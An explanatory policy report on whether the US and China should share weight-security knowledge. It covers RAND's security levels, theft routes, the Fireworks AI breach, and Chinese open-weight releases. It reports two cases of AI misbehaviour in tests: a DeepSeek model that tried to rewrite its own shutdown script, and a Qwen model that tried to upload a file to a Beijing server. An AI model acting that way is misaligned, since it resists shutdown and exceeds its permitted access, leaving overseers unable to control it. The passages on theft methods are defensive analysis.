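# Chinese open-weight AI models and the unequal stakes of the US and China in weight security

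## Model weights, open releases and weight theft

The leading US AI developers keep the weights of their strongest models secret, while Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have published the weights of many of their models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run and alter the model. Governments and companies therefore worry about weight theft, and a small research field studies how to prevent it. If the United States and China stood to lose equally from theft, each would have a reason to help the other prevent it. But if one country's developers give many of their models away, it is less clear why that country would want such help or why the other should offer it.

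### What copying the weights gives away

A large language model turns text into numbers, puts those numbers through a long sequence of calculations and turns the result back into text. Before training begins, the developer chooses the architecture, meaning the kind and order of the calculations. Training then adjusts the values used in the calculations until the model predicts its training material well. These values are called weights. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more, and without them the architecture produces gibberish.

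The policy research organisation RAND focused on weights in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) because they hold the result of the computing power, data and improvements in method that make training expensive. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A rival reproducing such a model would need all of those inputs, whereas a thief with the weights needs only the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run the model. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, GPT-4's reported training cost would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

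In practice a thief needs more than this. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so at one byte each it fills 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of any single chip. Running a model of that size takes a cluster of linked AI chips, software that divides the work among them, and engineers who can get an unfamiliar model working on both. Developers who publish weights often supply part of this, but a thief would have to manage without their help. Moonshot released K3 with software for running it and a 47-page technical report, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a news digest from deeplearning.ai.

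Not every thief could make money by selling access. In an informal post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to undercut OpenAI on price, unless nobody could previously buy access to the stolen model. Such a thief could only use the model privately, running it for its own research or military work, or removing its safeguards and using it in ways the developer would have refused.

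Weights also do not contain the knowledge needed to make the next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* locates that knowledge in source code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and notes that a brief conversation can pass some of it on. A rival that steals weights therefore gets a single model, which loses value as newer models appear.

### Downloadable, hosted and internal models

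An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", even though the developer may publish only the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that draws on experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, distinguishes several degrees of openness. It lists DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 as models with downloadable weights. BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, also came with its training data and code, under some restrictions on use. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run and retrain it, but may not know what data it was trained on or how to build another from scratch.

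Publication is also permanent. A website can take down its copy, but copies on other people's machines remain, and the developer cannot force anyone to correct them. RAND concluded in its 2024 report that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps secret. Most people use closed models online, through a chat window or a programming interface that lets other software send requests. The weights stay on machines that the developer or its cloud provider controls, and the customer receives only the output. The developer can monitor for misuse, fix faults for everyone at once, and withdraw the model.

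Other closed models never reach customers. Developers use them internally for research, for monitoring other models or for safety tests. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, lists some kinds that would be especially dangerous if stolen, such as versions without safeguards and versions deliberately trained to misbehave for study. The most capable models are probably among them too, at least for a time. Covino and Delaney argue in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* that the theft of these internal models threatens the US lead over China more than the theft of any model on public sale.

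### How weights leave a company

Weight security means the measures that stop outsiders and insiders from copying secret weights. RAND catalogued 38 methods of attack in nine categories, after interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Many of these methods, such as exploiting faulty software, stealing passwords or finding a less protected copy of the data, are familiar from other computer crime. Stray copies are a concern with weights. According to *Security*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, some developers still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected this to become less common.

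Insiders can steal weights without elaborate technical methods. An employee may act out of grievance, or because of bribery or blackmail, and a foreign intelligence service may get its own candidate hired. RAND's experts disagreed about how feasible many of the more exotic methods are, such as reading data from a machine's electronic emissions, but they broadly agreed that the risk from insiders was significant.

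Attackers can also reach a developer through its suppliers, because it depends on cloud companies, contractors, equipment makers and other people's code. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in April 2026 a group of unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access given to a contractor, on the day Anthropic began a limited release of the model. They gained only the use of the model, a much smaller loss than theft of the weights because Anthropic could cut them off.

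Weights can also leak through people who received them legitimately. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an early customer's employee had leaked one of its models. RAND was referring to these cases when it counted one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model among the most capable of its day.

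The size of the weight files gives defenders one advantage. Several terabytes take time to move, and a company can make a quick theft harder by limiting how much data can leave its network in a given period. These limits don't protect a model's architecture, which an engineer can remember.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report also introduced the five-level scale, SL1 to SL5, that developers and governments now use to discuss weight security. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker a developer's defences can withstand.

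| Level | Attacker the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, including many foreign intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

To set the security levels, RAND asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each of the 38 methods against an ordinary technology company. RAND then assigned the defence against each method to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use that method. Eight of the methods were feasible only for the two strongest of the five classes, which is partly why SL4 costs so much more than SL3.

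The top two levels, SL4 and SL5, differ as much in the attacker's effort as in who the attacker is. The same intelligence service may be an SL4 problem in a routine operation and an SL5 problem when its government has made one company's weights a priority. RAND says an SL4 system can "likely" stop most standard operations, but for SL5 it requires only a plausible claim of protection. The scale also assumes a foreign thief working in secret. RAND warned that protection would be significantly harder than its analysis implies for companies in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against targets on their own soil.

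*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the leading developers were at roughly SL3 in mid-2026. If that is right, they could expect to stop a criminal gang but could not count on stopping a state, even one making no special effort. The estimate is one author's interpretation of the companies' incomplete disclosures. Anthropic has described some SL4 measures, including allowing machines to run only approved programs, and its limits on outgoing data partly meet another SL4 requirement. OpenAI has published less. Across the wider industry, Bengio and colleagues found that some developers had committed to protecting against crime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments.

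The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft written with the help of AI developers and government partners, aims to keep SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, but warns that some of its requirements approach what only governments can now do. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, rank a tamper-proof hardware module for weights among the ten most important things the field still has to develop. Several of them disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. Competition adds to the financial and engineering difficulties. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* treats SL3 as appropriate for the models of the time and argues that even a safety-minded company should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful competitors would overtake it.

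### Theft, distillation and lawful download

Theft here means copying secret weights without permission. An intruder who breaks into a developer's servers and copies the weights gets the model with all its abilities, and can run it outside the developer's control.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company might buy ordinary access to a closed model, ask it a few million questions, and train its own model on the answers. The company never sees the weights, but its model gains some of the original's ability. Whether this is legitimate depends on the terms of service and on who is asking, and US and Chinese developers openly dispute it. RAND listed distillation among its 38 methods because the resulting model can mimic a stolen one. But distillation and weight theft require largely different defences. Securing the weights doesn't stop a paying customer from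 saving the answers, so a developer worried about distillation has to monitor its accounts and traffic.

Downloading an open-weight model is neither of these, because the developer has invited people to do it, though sometimes with conditions. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but a company that earns more than $20 million a year and sells access to models as a service must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. A company that ignored this requirement would be breaching a licence rather than stealing a secret.

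### The public record of weight theft

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented case of weight theft. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks do not contradict this, because both developers had already given the weights to outsiders they chose. Hackers had broken into AI companies, however. In 2023, one got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about the company's technology, but no public evidence showed that this or any other intruder had stolen a model.

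The finding still appears to hold for the leading developers in early December 2026, but it has become less certain for smaller companies. Fireworks AI, a US company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, disclosed in early October that an intruder had used its internal credentials. On 9 November it added that the intruder had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Two Chinese-language accounts, 林's *警惕AI資安風險* (2026) and 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), describe the models more precisely as unfinished weights.

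A second intrusion followed on 24 October. The attackers first compromised an outside cloud provider and from there reached Fireworks' development machines, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

The Fireworks incident is the closest case to a confirmed weight theft so far, but none of these accounts establishes that anyone took a usable model. The weights belonged to customers' unfinished projects, and many such projects adapt models that are already public. The attackers seem to have been attempting "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a victim's paid access to AI models and resell it, so they may not have been seeking the weights. In its first notice, Fireworks reported no sign that anyone had accessed customers' models. The company and its outside investigators took about a month to find that someone had.

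A state that stole weights would be harder to catch than a criminal. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that advanced intrusions usually go on for years before anyone discovers them. A criminal who sells or publishes stolen weights reveals the theft, whereas an intelligence service can use them secretly on its own computers. The lack of known thefts is therefore fair evidence that criminals have not yet stolen a leading model, but weak evidence that governments have not.

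## The argument that the stakes are unequal

When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026, they agreed to open talks on AI between their governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors, such as criminal and terrorist groups. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) suggests that the talks could also cover how to make models harder to attack. Either subject could lead the two countries to exchange knowledge about how to protect secret weights. The case against such an exchange starts from the difference in how the two countries' developers treat their weights.

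### The argument in six steps

1. The leading US developers keep the weights of their strongest models secret.
2. The leading Chinese developers publish the weights of theirs.
3. The United States therefore has more to lose from weight theft than China has.
4. Knowledge of how to protect weights also helps a thief who wants to steal them.
5. An exchange would therefore give China little useful defence and much help in attack, at the expense of US security.
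6. So the United States has no reason to offer an exchange, and China has little reason to ask for one.

These steps come from several authors, who were mostly writing about export controls, distillation or AI safety research in general. None of them concludes that the two governments should keep their weight-security knowledge from each other.

### Why theft would cost the United States more

Lohn (2026) comes closest to stating the first half of the argument in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission. Lohn describes US companies as trying to build the most capable systems regardless of cost, and Chinese companies as seeking wide adoption by offering free models that are good enough for many purposes. Even large US companies use the Chinese models, because they can run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic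 or Alphabet. A developer that publishes its weights to gain wide adoption has no use for better security to protect them.

In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. MacCarthy and Schonander write that China's models are "almost all" open. However, there are signs of a more cautious policy. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* notes that Xi called for security and control as well as openness in a July 2026 speech.

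A secret model is worth stealing only if it can do something that a free one cannot, so the difference in secrecy does not by itself show that the United States would lose more from theft. The argument also depends on a difference in capability. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and that they generally trail the best closed US models, though by a narrowing margin.

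The US Commerce Department built this reasoning into an export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any foreign country, but required none for open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one. *The open weight paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the department as reasoning that anyone who wanted to use a model against the United States would have "no incentive to divert" the weights of a weaker closed one. The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

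The rule's reasoning still offers a way to value secret weights. Their value to a thief depends on how far the model exceeds the best one anyone can download, not on what it cost to train. A Chinese developer that publishes its best model therefore has no secret weights worth stealing, whereas a US developer with a much stronger internal model has a great deal to lose. But *The open weight paradox* notes that each better open model would have extended the exemption to more closed ones, and by the same logic each strong Chinese release leaves fewer US models worth stealing.

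The department's test leaves out some motives for theft. Lohn notes that because Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public, China would have to steal it even to find out what it can do. Lohn thinks China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, but that those reasons are growing because the leading models have begun to give an advantage in finding and exploiting software flaws.

US authors describe the possible loss as severe. Covino and Delaney write that stolen internal models could strengthen China's military as well as its economy. Gekker and colleagues write that theft could erase years of technological advantage and worsen the race between countries. Toner (2026), however, warned the US Senate not to base policy on the assumption that Chinese advances come solely from theft. If Chinese developers can close much of the gap by their own work, a stolen model saves them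 less time, and the US loss is smaller than the first two accounts suggest.

### Whether knowledge of defence helps a thief

The fourth step has the least direct support. A defender that explains its security in detail tells a listener what to expect, and perhaps what the defender has overlooked. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) accepts this part of the argument, stating that the specific measures a developer uses to protect its weights "must remain confidential" and that any joint work must avoid exposing weaknesses in existing systems.

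Yet the same paper lists standards for protecting weights among the areas where rivals might cooperate. Its examples include joint research on cryptography for very large models and ways for an outsider to check a developer's security without seeing the weights. It cites international cryptographic standards as a precedent, since countries helped write them and then built their own secure systems. The paper therefore supports the fourth step for the details of a particular company's defences, but not for general standards.

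Knight and Singer make a similar distinction for safety testing in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026). They want the two countries to discuss how to organise tests for dangerous abilities, but to withhold the particular techniques that make a model misbehave. This distinction fits weight security less well. Two testing teams can agree on a procedure without revealing their best techniques, but a company that explains why it chose a certain defence may reveal which attack it fears.

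RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that safety research often makes models more capable. For instance, training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it more useful as well as better behaved, and a test of hacking ability can double as training material for hacking. This is a reason for caution about sharing safety research, but it hardly applies to weight security, because a better way of storing weights does not make the model more capable. The danger in sharing a storage method is that the other side may learn how to break in.

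### What either side might ask for

The final steps combine these claims, and the evidence for them is mostly about the political mood. The chairmen who introduced the House report compare Chinese models to the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which the United States later spent billions of dollars removing. Lohn urges Congress to demand assurances that AI developers can protect their technology before giving them more public support, so that the benefits do not go to China. In this climate, an administration that offered China advice on security would have to explain why.

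The one Chinese request on record was for access to a US model, not for security advice. After Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos had found unknown software vulnerabilities, a Chinese think tank asked to use the model, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. MacCarthy and Schonander, who recount this, argue that the official talks should not cover access to US models. A single request from a think tank is weak evidence of what the Chinese government wants, but it fits the claim that China wants the models more than it wants advice on guarding them.

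### The unstated premise

Even if all the claims about China are right, it doesn't follow that the United States has no reason to help. That conclusion also requires the premise that a state gains nothing when its rival's weights are safe, and the six steps don't include it.

That premise is doubtful where someone else might steal the weights. Suppose a Chinese company keeps a model secret because it is good at attacking hospital networks, and a criminal group steals it. The group could attack American hospitals, so better security at the Chinese company would also protect Americans. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, US and Chinese contributors agree that both countries have an interest in preventing such groups from misusing AI. Bessent said the purpose of the official talks was to address the same concern, according to the newsletter article *China US launch AI dialogue*.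 RAND cites a Cold War precedent in which the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The United States did so because Soviet control over Soviet weapons made Americans safer.

Chinese openness partly supports the premise, though, because helping a developer guard weights that it will publish next month protects nobody. The premise is therefore reasonable for the models that Chinese developers release, but much weaker for any dangerous model that they keep private.

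Better security might also lead a rival to take more risks. RAND reports that US officials decided against sharing permissive action links (PALs) with Pakistan partly because they feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness. By analogy, a developer confident in its security might build a model it would otherwise have thought too dangerous to have. In that case, a rival's better security could leave a state worse off.

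### A formula for the benefit of an exchange

A simple sum shows how much each assumption matters. For side i, which may be either country, the net benefit of an exchange is

B = V(d − e) + S + A − L

V is what side i would lose if someone stole what it keeps secret. What side i learns lowers its yearly chance of a theft by d, and what it reveals raises that chance by e, so V(d − e) is its expected gain or loss from the change in its own security. The other terms depend on the rival's security. S is side i's benefit when third parties cannot steal the rival's models, A is its gain in ability to steal from the rival, and L is its loss when the rival becomes harder to spy on.

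All the numbers below are invented. They turn the six-step argument into arithmetic and are not estimates.

| Term | US | China | China if it kept its best models secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, value of secrets | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| d, fall in theft risk | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| e, rise in theft risk | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| V(d − e) | −4 | 1.6 | 8 |
| S, safety from third parties | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, help in stealing | 0 | 3 | 3 |
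| L, loss of spying | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, net benefit | −5 | 4.6 | 11 |

The US column assumes that US developers hold most of the valuable secrets and already know most of what China could teach them. RAND's assessment gives this some support. It judged the United States clearly ahead in technical AI safety, though it thought Americans could learn from China's experience with reporting AI incidents. With these numbers, the US risk of theft falls by one percentage point because of what the United States learns and rises by five because of what it reveals, for an expected loss of 4. Setting S to zero includes the unstated premise in the calculation. A is zero because there is little to steal from developers who publish, and the United States loses another 1 because its intelligence agencies find Chinese companies a little harder to watch.

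China has fewer secrets, so even a large improvement in its defences is worth only 1.6. It gains 1 because slightly more secure US models are less likely to reach a group that might attack China, and loses 1 because those models are also harder for China to spy on. Its largest gain, 3, comes from knowing more about how to steal US weights. This is less than the 5 the United States expects to lose through its disclosures, on the assumption that a thief gets less out of a model than its owner does. Lohn suggests this might be true of China in particular because Beijing may distrust foreign models, which can carry their designers' views or hidden triggers.

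Attack therefore accounts for more than half of China's gains in the base case (3 out of 5.6, before subtracting L). If China's secrets were worth 100, as in the last column, better defence would be worth 8 and attack would account for only a quarter of the gains. Openness reduces the benefit from defence by 6.4 units but does not change the benefit from stealing.

The numbers also show a problem with the last step of the argument. China's net benefit in the base case is positive, so it has a reason to ask for an exchange, though not a very defensive one. A US official who believed these figures would expect China to be interested and would suspect its motives. The official could more easily take the request at face value if China had valuable secrets of its own.

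US losses, however, stay at 5 in both cases, because the US sum doesn't include the value of China's secrets. The United States refuses because it reveals more than it learns and places no value on safer Chinese weights. Chinese openness affects that decision only indirectly, by making it reasonable to set S and A at zero. If China began to keep dangerous models secret, the United States would have to reconsider both figures, since criminals could then steal those models from China and US spies would have reason to want them.

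The formula is crude in other ways. It treats every theft as a loss of the whole of V, and it adds terms that are not independent, since the same US disclosure raises both the US risk of theft and China's ability to steal. The value of e also depends on the subject of the exchange. A discussion of published standards might leave it close to zero, whereas a tour of a US data centre could push it well above 0.05.

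### Absolute and relative gains

B measures an absolute gain, or how much better off a state would be with the exchange than without it. A relative gain is the amount by which one state's benefit exceeds the other's. International relations scholars use the distinction to explain why rivals sometimes reject agreements that would leave both better off.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a narrower exchange limited to general standards were worth 2 units to the United States and 10 to China. Both governments would accept if they cared only about their own gains. But China would gain 8 units more than the United States, which might refuse if it expected China to use that advantage against it. If the United States subtracts k from the exchange's value for each extra unit China gains, the exchange is worth 2 − 8k to it, and it would refuse if k were above 0.25.

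Bucknall and colleagues describe a general form of this motive, in which a state that leads in strategically important AI may decline to cooperate because its rival would improve relative to it. They are discussing AI safety research, where cooperation might directly improve the rival's models. The concern applies less easily to weight security. V already includes the harm that China could do with a stolen US model, so anyone who adds a penalty for relative gains has to avoid counting that harm twice. The rest of China's gain is mostly better defence. A Chinese company that loses fewer secrets to criminals is better off, but that alone brings it no closer to overtaking a US one.

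In the base case, the United States loses from the exchange in absolute terms, so it doesn't need an argument about relative gains to object. Relative gains matter for a more careful exchange in which the United States gains in absolute terms, and they would matter more if China stopped publishing. If the value of China's secrets is then set at 100 instead of 20, China gains 11 from the original exchange instead of 4.6. Its interest in defence is more genuine in that case, and a US government that dislikes relative losses has more to object to.

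How much weight Washington should give to relative gains depends partly on how long an advantage lasts. RAND concedes that China's researchers will probably discover most of the same technical secrets eventually, so withholding them only delays China. But it argues that a lead of even a few months could be important, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster.

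## What Chinese developers publish and what they keep

The claim that China has little to lose from weight theft depends on its developers publishing their best models. Most leading Chinese developers still publish strong models, but two recent decisions weaken the claim. On 16 November 2026, Alibaba launched a new flagship, Qwen4-Max, and kept its weights closed. On 3 December, DeepSeek set conditions that could lead it to withhold the weights of its most capable future models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

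### The release record

DeepSeek publishes weights mainly under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell a model with almost no conditions, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026). DeepSeek's V4 Pro is free to download. KrASIA reports that the Trump administration has raised the idea of banning Chinese open-weight models and that US technology companies large and small oppose restrictions.

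Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (Fortune, 2026). *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes it as the largest and best-performing open-weight model until then. Its licence, with the condition on large resellers, is stricter than DeepSeek's. Moonshot has since produced Kimi K3.1 and K3.1 Pro. Alibaba used both as rivals in its November benchmark comparisons, which don't establish whether anyone can download either model.

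Z.ai has also released large models openly. Tech Policy Press lists its GLM 5.2, along with DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, as releases the Chinese government could have stopped but did not. ByteDance and Tencent have mixed records. ByteDance sells its main Doubao models as an online service, but in August 2025 it published a smaller model, Seed-OSS-36B, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Tencent published Hunyuan-A13B in June 2025 under its own licence, which excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Both releases are too old to show whether either company now publishes its strongest models.

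Alibaba publishes many smaller Qwen models but has usually kept the largest, called Max, for its own online services. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Max* (2025) introduced the model of that name and gave developers sample code for sending requests to Alibaba's servers. Qwen3.7-Max was also closed, like the other top Qwen models since late 2025, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. Alibaba unveiled Qwen3.8-Max on 2 August 2026, seventeen days after Kimi K3, and released its weights within a week, the first time it had done so for a Max model.

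Qwen4-Max followed three months later. Alibaba's launch post did not mention publishing Qwen4-Max's weights and promised only to open smaller Qwen4 models, according to a Korean summary, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). TechNode reported that one of these, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came out in early December. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts the closed weights with those of earlier Qwen flagships. Over a longer period, though, Qwen4-Max looks like a return to normal after the exception of Qwen3.8-Max.

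So at least one leading Chinese developer has a flagship model whose weights a thief could steal. By the reasoning of the US export rule, a closed model is worth stealing only for what it can do beyond the best open-weight model. In Alibaba's own charts, as Stan describes them, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on the coding test DeepSWE v1.1, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Qwen4-Max came first in four of the launch post's 16 benchmarks. If K3.1's weights are or become public, a thief has little reason to want Qwen4-Max except for the tasks where it leads.

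Alibaba also sells access to Qwen4-Max at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, so most people who want to use it can pay for it. Theft would appeal mainly to someone who wanted to remove the safeguards or hide what they were doing. Alibaba says it removed training data meant to improve the model's attack skills. That should make the weights less useful to a criminal, though a capable thief could train some of those skills back in.

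### What stays secret after an open release

The weights a company publishes may lack some capabilities of the model it sells. Qwen3.8-Max can interpret images and video, but *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the downloadable version handles only text. Anyone who wanted the image and video capabilities had to use Alibaba's service.

The weights of every published model are secret for a time. The Decoder reported that Alibaba put Qwen3.8-Max online while planning to release its weights the following week. Alibaba must have had the model for some time before that to test it. A developer that has just published one model is also usually working on the next.

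Suppose, for illustration, that thieves have a steady 10% chance per year of stealing whatever a company is keeping secret. If the company publishes each model three months after finishing it, the chance of losing any particular model before publication is about 2.6%. But if it always has another unpublished model on its servers, its chance of losing something in a given year is still about 10%. Publication mostly reduces the harm from theft, since the thief's advantage lasts three months at most. A Chinese developer with an open-weight policy therefore benefits somewhat from weight security all year round, though less than one that keeps its models secret for longer.

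Keeping few copies, tightly controlling access and limiting how much data can leave the network protect unreleased models, withheld parts of models and closed flagships such as Qwen4-Max. These measures give less protection to a developer's other secrets.

Training data is one of the things Chinese developers keep. *开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个“首次” 应借助开源顺势推动AI 普惠化平权化发展* (2025), a Chinese policy paper, notes that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires complete code and transparency about training data as well as public weights. DeepSeek does not meet that definition. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* scores it zero on disclosure of how it acquires data. The company's statements mention web pages, e-books and licensed material only in general terms. Training datasets can be very large, so limits on outgoing data offer them some protection too. A company also needs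 to control who can read its data stores, and its suppliers have to guard their own copies.

Code and methods are harder to contain because they are small. DeepSeek and Moonshot describe much of their work in technical reports, but these reports can leave out the training code, failed experiments and plans for the next model. Employees can remember much of this, so developers protect it by restricting who can see the code, separating projects and, where the law allows, setting employment terms.

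Developers also keep private the systems that run their online services, including the software that divides requests among chips and the filters that check what users send and receive. An intruder who controlled these systems could read customers' requests or use the model at the developer's expense, even if the weights were already public. Customer data needs separate protection, such as encryption and quick deletion. The intruder at Fireworks AI reached some customer data along with the unfinished weights.

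A Chinese company that published every model would therefore still want good computer security, but most of what it needed would be ordinary knowledge that it could buy from security companies or learn from public standards. It would have a use for US developers' specialised knowledge of guarding weights only if it had unpublished weights of its own.

### Why they publish and what could make them stop

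Open release has won Chinese developers a large foreign audience. Tech Policy Press argues that DeepSeek's release showed that China was less far behind than many people had thought, and that the later Qwen releases put Chinese technology into workflows around the world. Competition at home also encourages open release. Alibaba released a Max model openly for the first time shortly after Kimi K3 became the most discussed open model.

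Openness also helps with customers who distrust a Chinese online service, since they can keep their data in-house and examine how the model behaves. This doesn't remove every worry. The Canadian developer Cohere said in October that the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test, Stan reports. But Cohere was running the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could observe the attempt, which a customer of an online service usually can't do.

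Publication probably helps with hiring too, since researchers can point to work that outsiders have used and examined. US export controls have limited Chinese access to advanced AI chips, and a developer that publishes its weights does not have to supply all the computing power itself, because users can run the model on chips they find themselves. This benefit shrinks as models become cheaper to run. Alibaba says the average cost of a task on one of its internal tests fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max.

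Publishing weights is commercially risky because other companies can then sell access to the model without having paid to train it. This is presumably why Moonshot restricts large resellers. Alibaba currently publishes smaller models and sells access to its largest online, which helps it gain an audience without giving away its main product. Alibaba emphasised safety in its launch announcement for Qwen4-Max, but it had kept Max models closed before, and as a seller of cloud services it has an obvious commercial reason to do so.

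*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) describes the long-term viability of the companies' business strategies as uncertain. It adds that government support has played a substantial role in the growth of Chinese open-weight models and may not continue. Beijing has since proposed export controls on advanced models, which could end some releases even if the companies want to continue them. Companies might also withhold models they consider too dangerous to publish, and DeepSeek has now set out how it would decide this.

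### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

Until recently, DeepSeek disclosed little about dangerous abilities in its models. In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a report that the company had quietly tested its systems for the most serious risks, but the scope and timing of the tests were unavailable. By November 2026, DeepSeek had commissioned an outside evaluation of its V4 Pro 0813 model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings and that the two sides agreed on the fee in advance.

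About a week later, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its internal policy on systemic risk. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that the company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights. But it now treats releasing weights and launching an online service as separate decisions, so approval for one does not carry over to the other. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that the filters on DeepSeek's servers are not included when someone downloads the weights.

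The policy covers four areas of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological harm
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving people on a large scale
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model

In *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, 赵 (2026) lists behaviours that count as loss of control, including self-replication, seeking power and resisting changes to the model's goals.

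In each area, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A model may be able to deceive people, for example, without tending to do so. The answer about safeguards can differ between an online service and a download of the same model.

Before publishing weights, DeepSeek must therefore test the model without its external filters. In the outside evaluation, according to ChinaTechNews, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. This is one behaviour in an artificial test, but a company that tested only the filtered version would have greatly underestimated how often people running the weights themselves might see it.

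DeepSeek then compares the model with two groups of existing ones. The first consists of open-weight models that anyone can download, and the second of leading closed models that are available online. The result places the model in one of three tiers for each area of risk:

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
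| L2 | At or above the best open-weight model but below leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards, testing without filters and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above leading closed models | A documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. At L2, the company must also consider releasing the model in stages and must prefer safeguards that still work after publication. These could include changes to the model itself, but not a filter on DeepSeek's servers. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek may pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

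The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases, but the committee is less independent because it includes people from the teams that build and sell the models.

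### How one model can fall into three tiers

DeepSeek grades each area separately and ignores a model's overall ranking. Suppose it tests a new model and gets the following invented scores, where higher numbers mean more dangerous ability.

| Risk area | Best open model | Best closed model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
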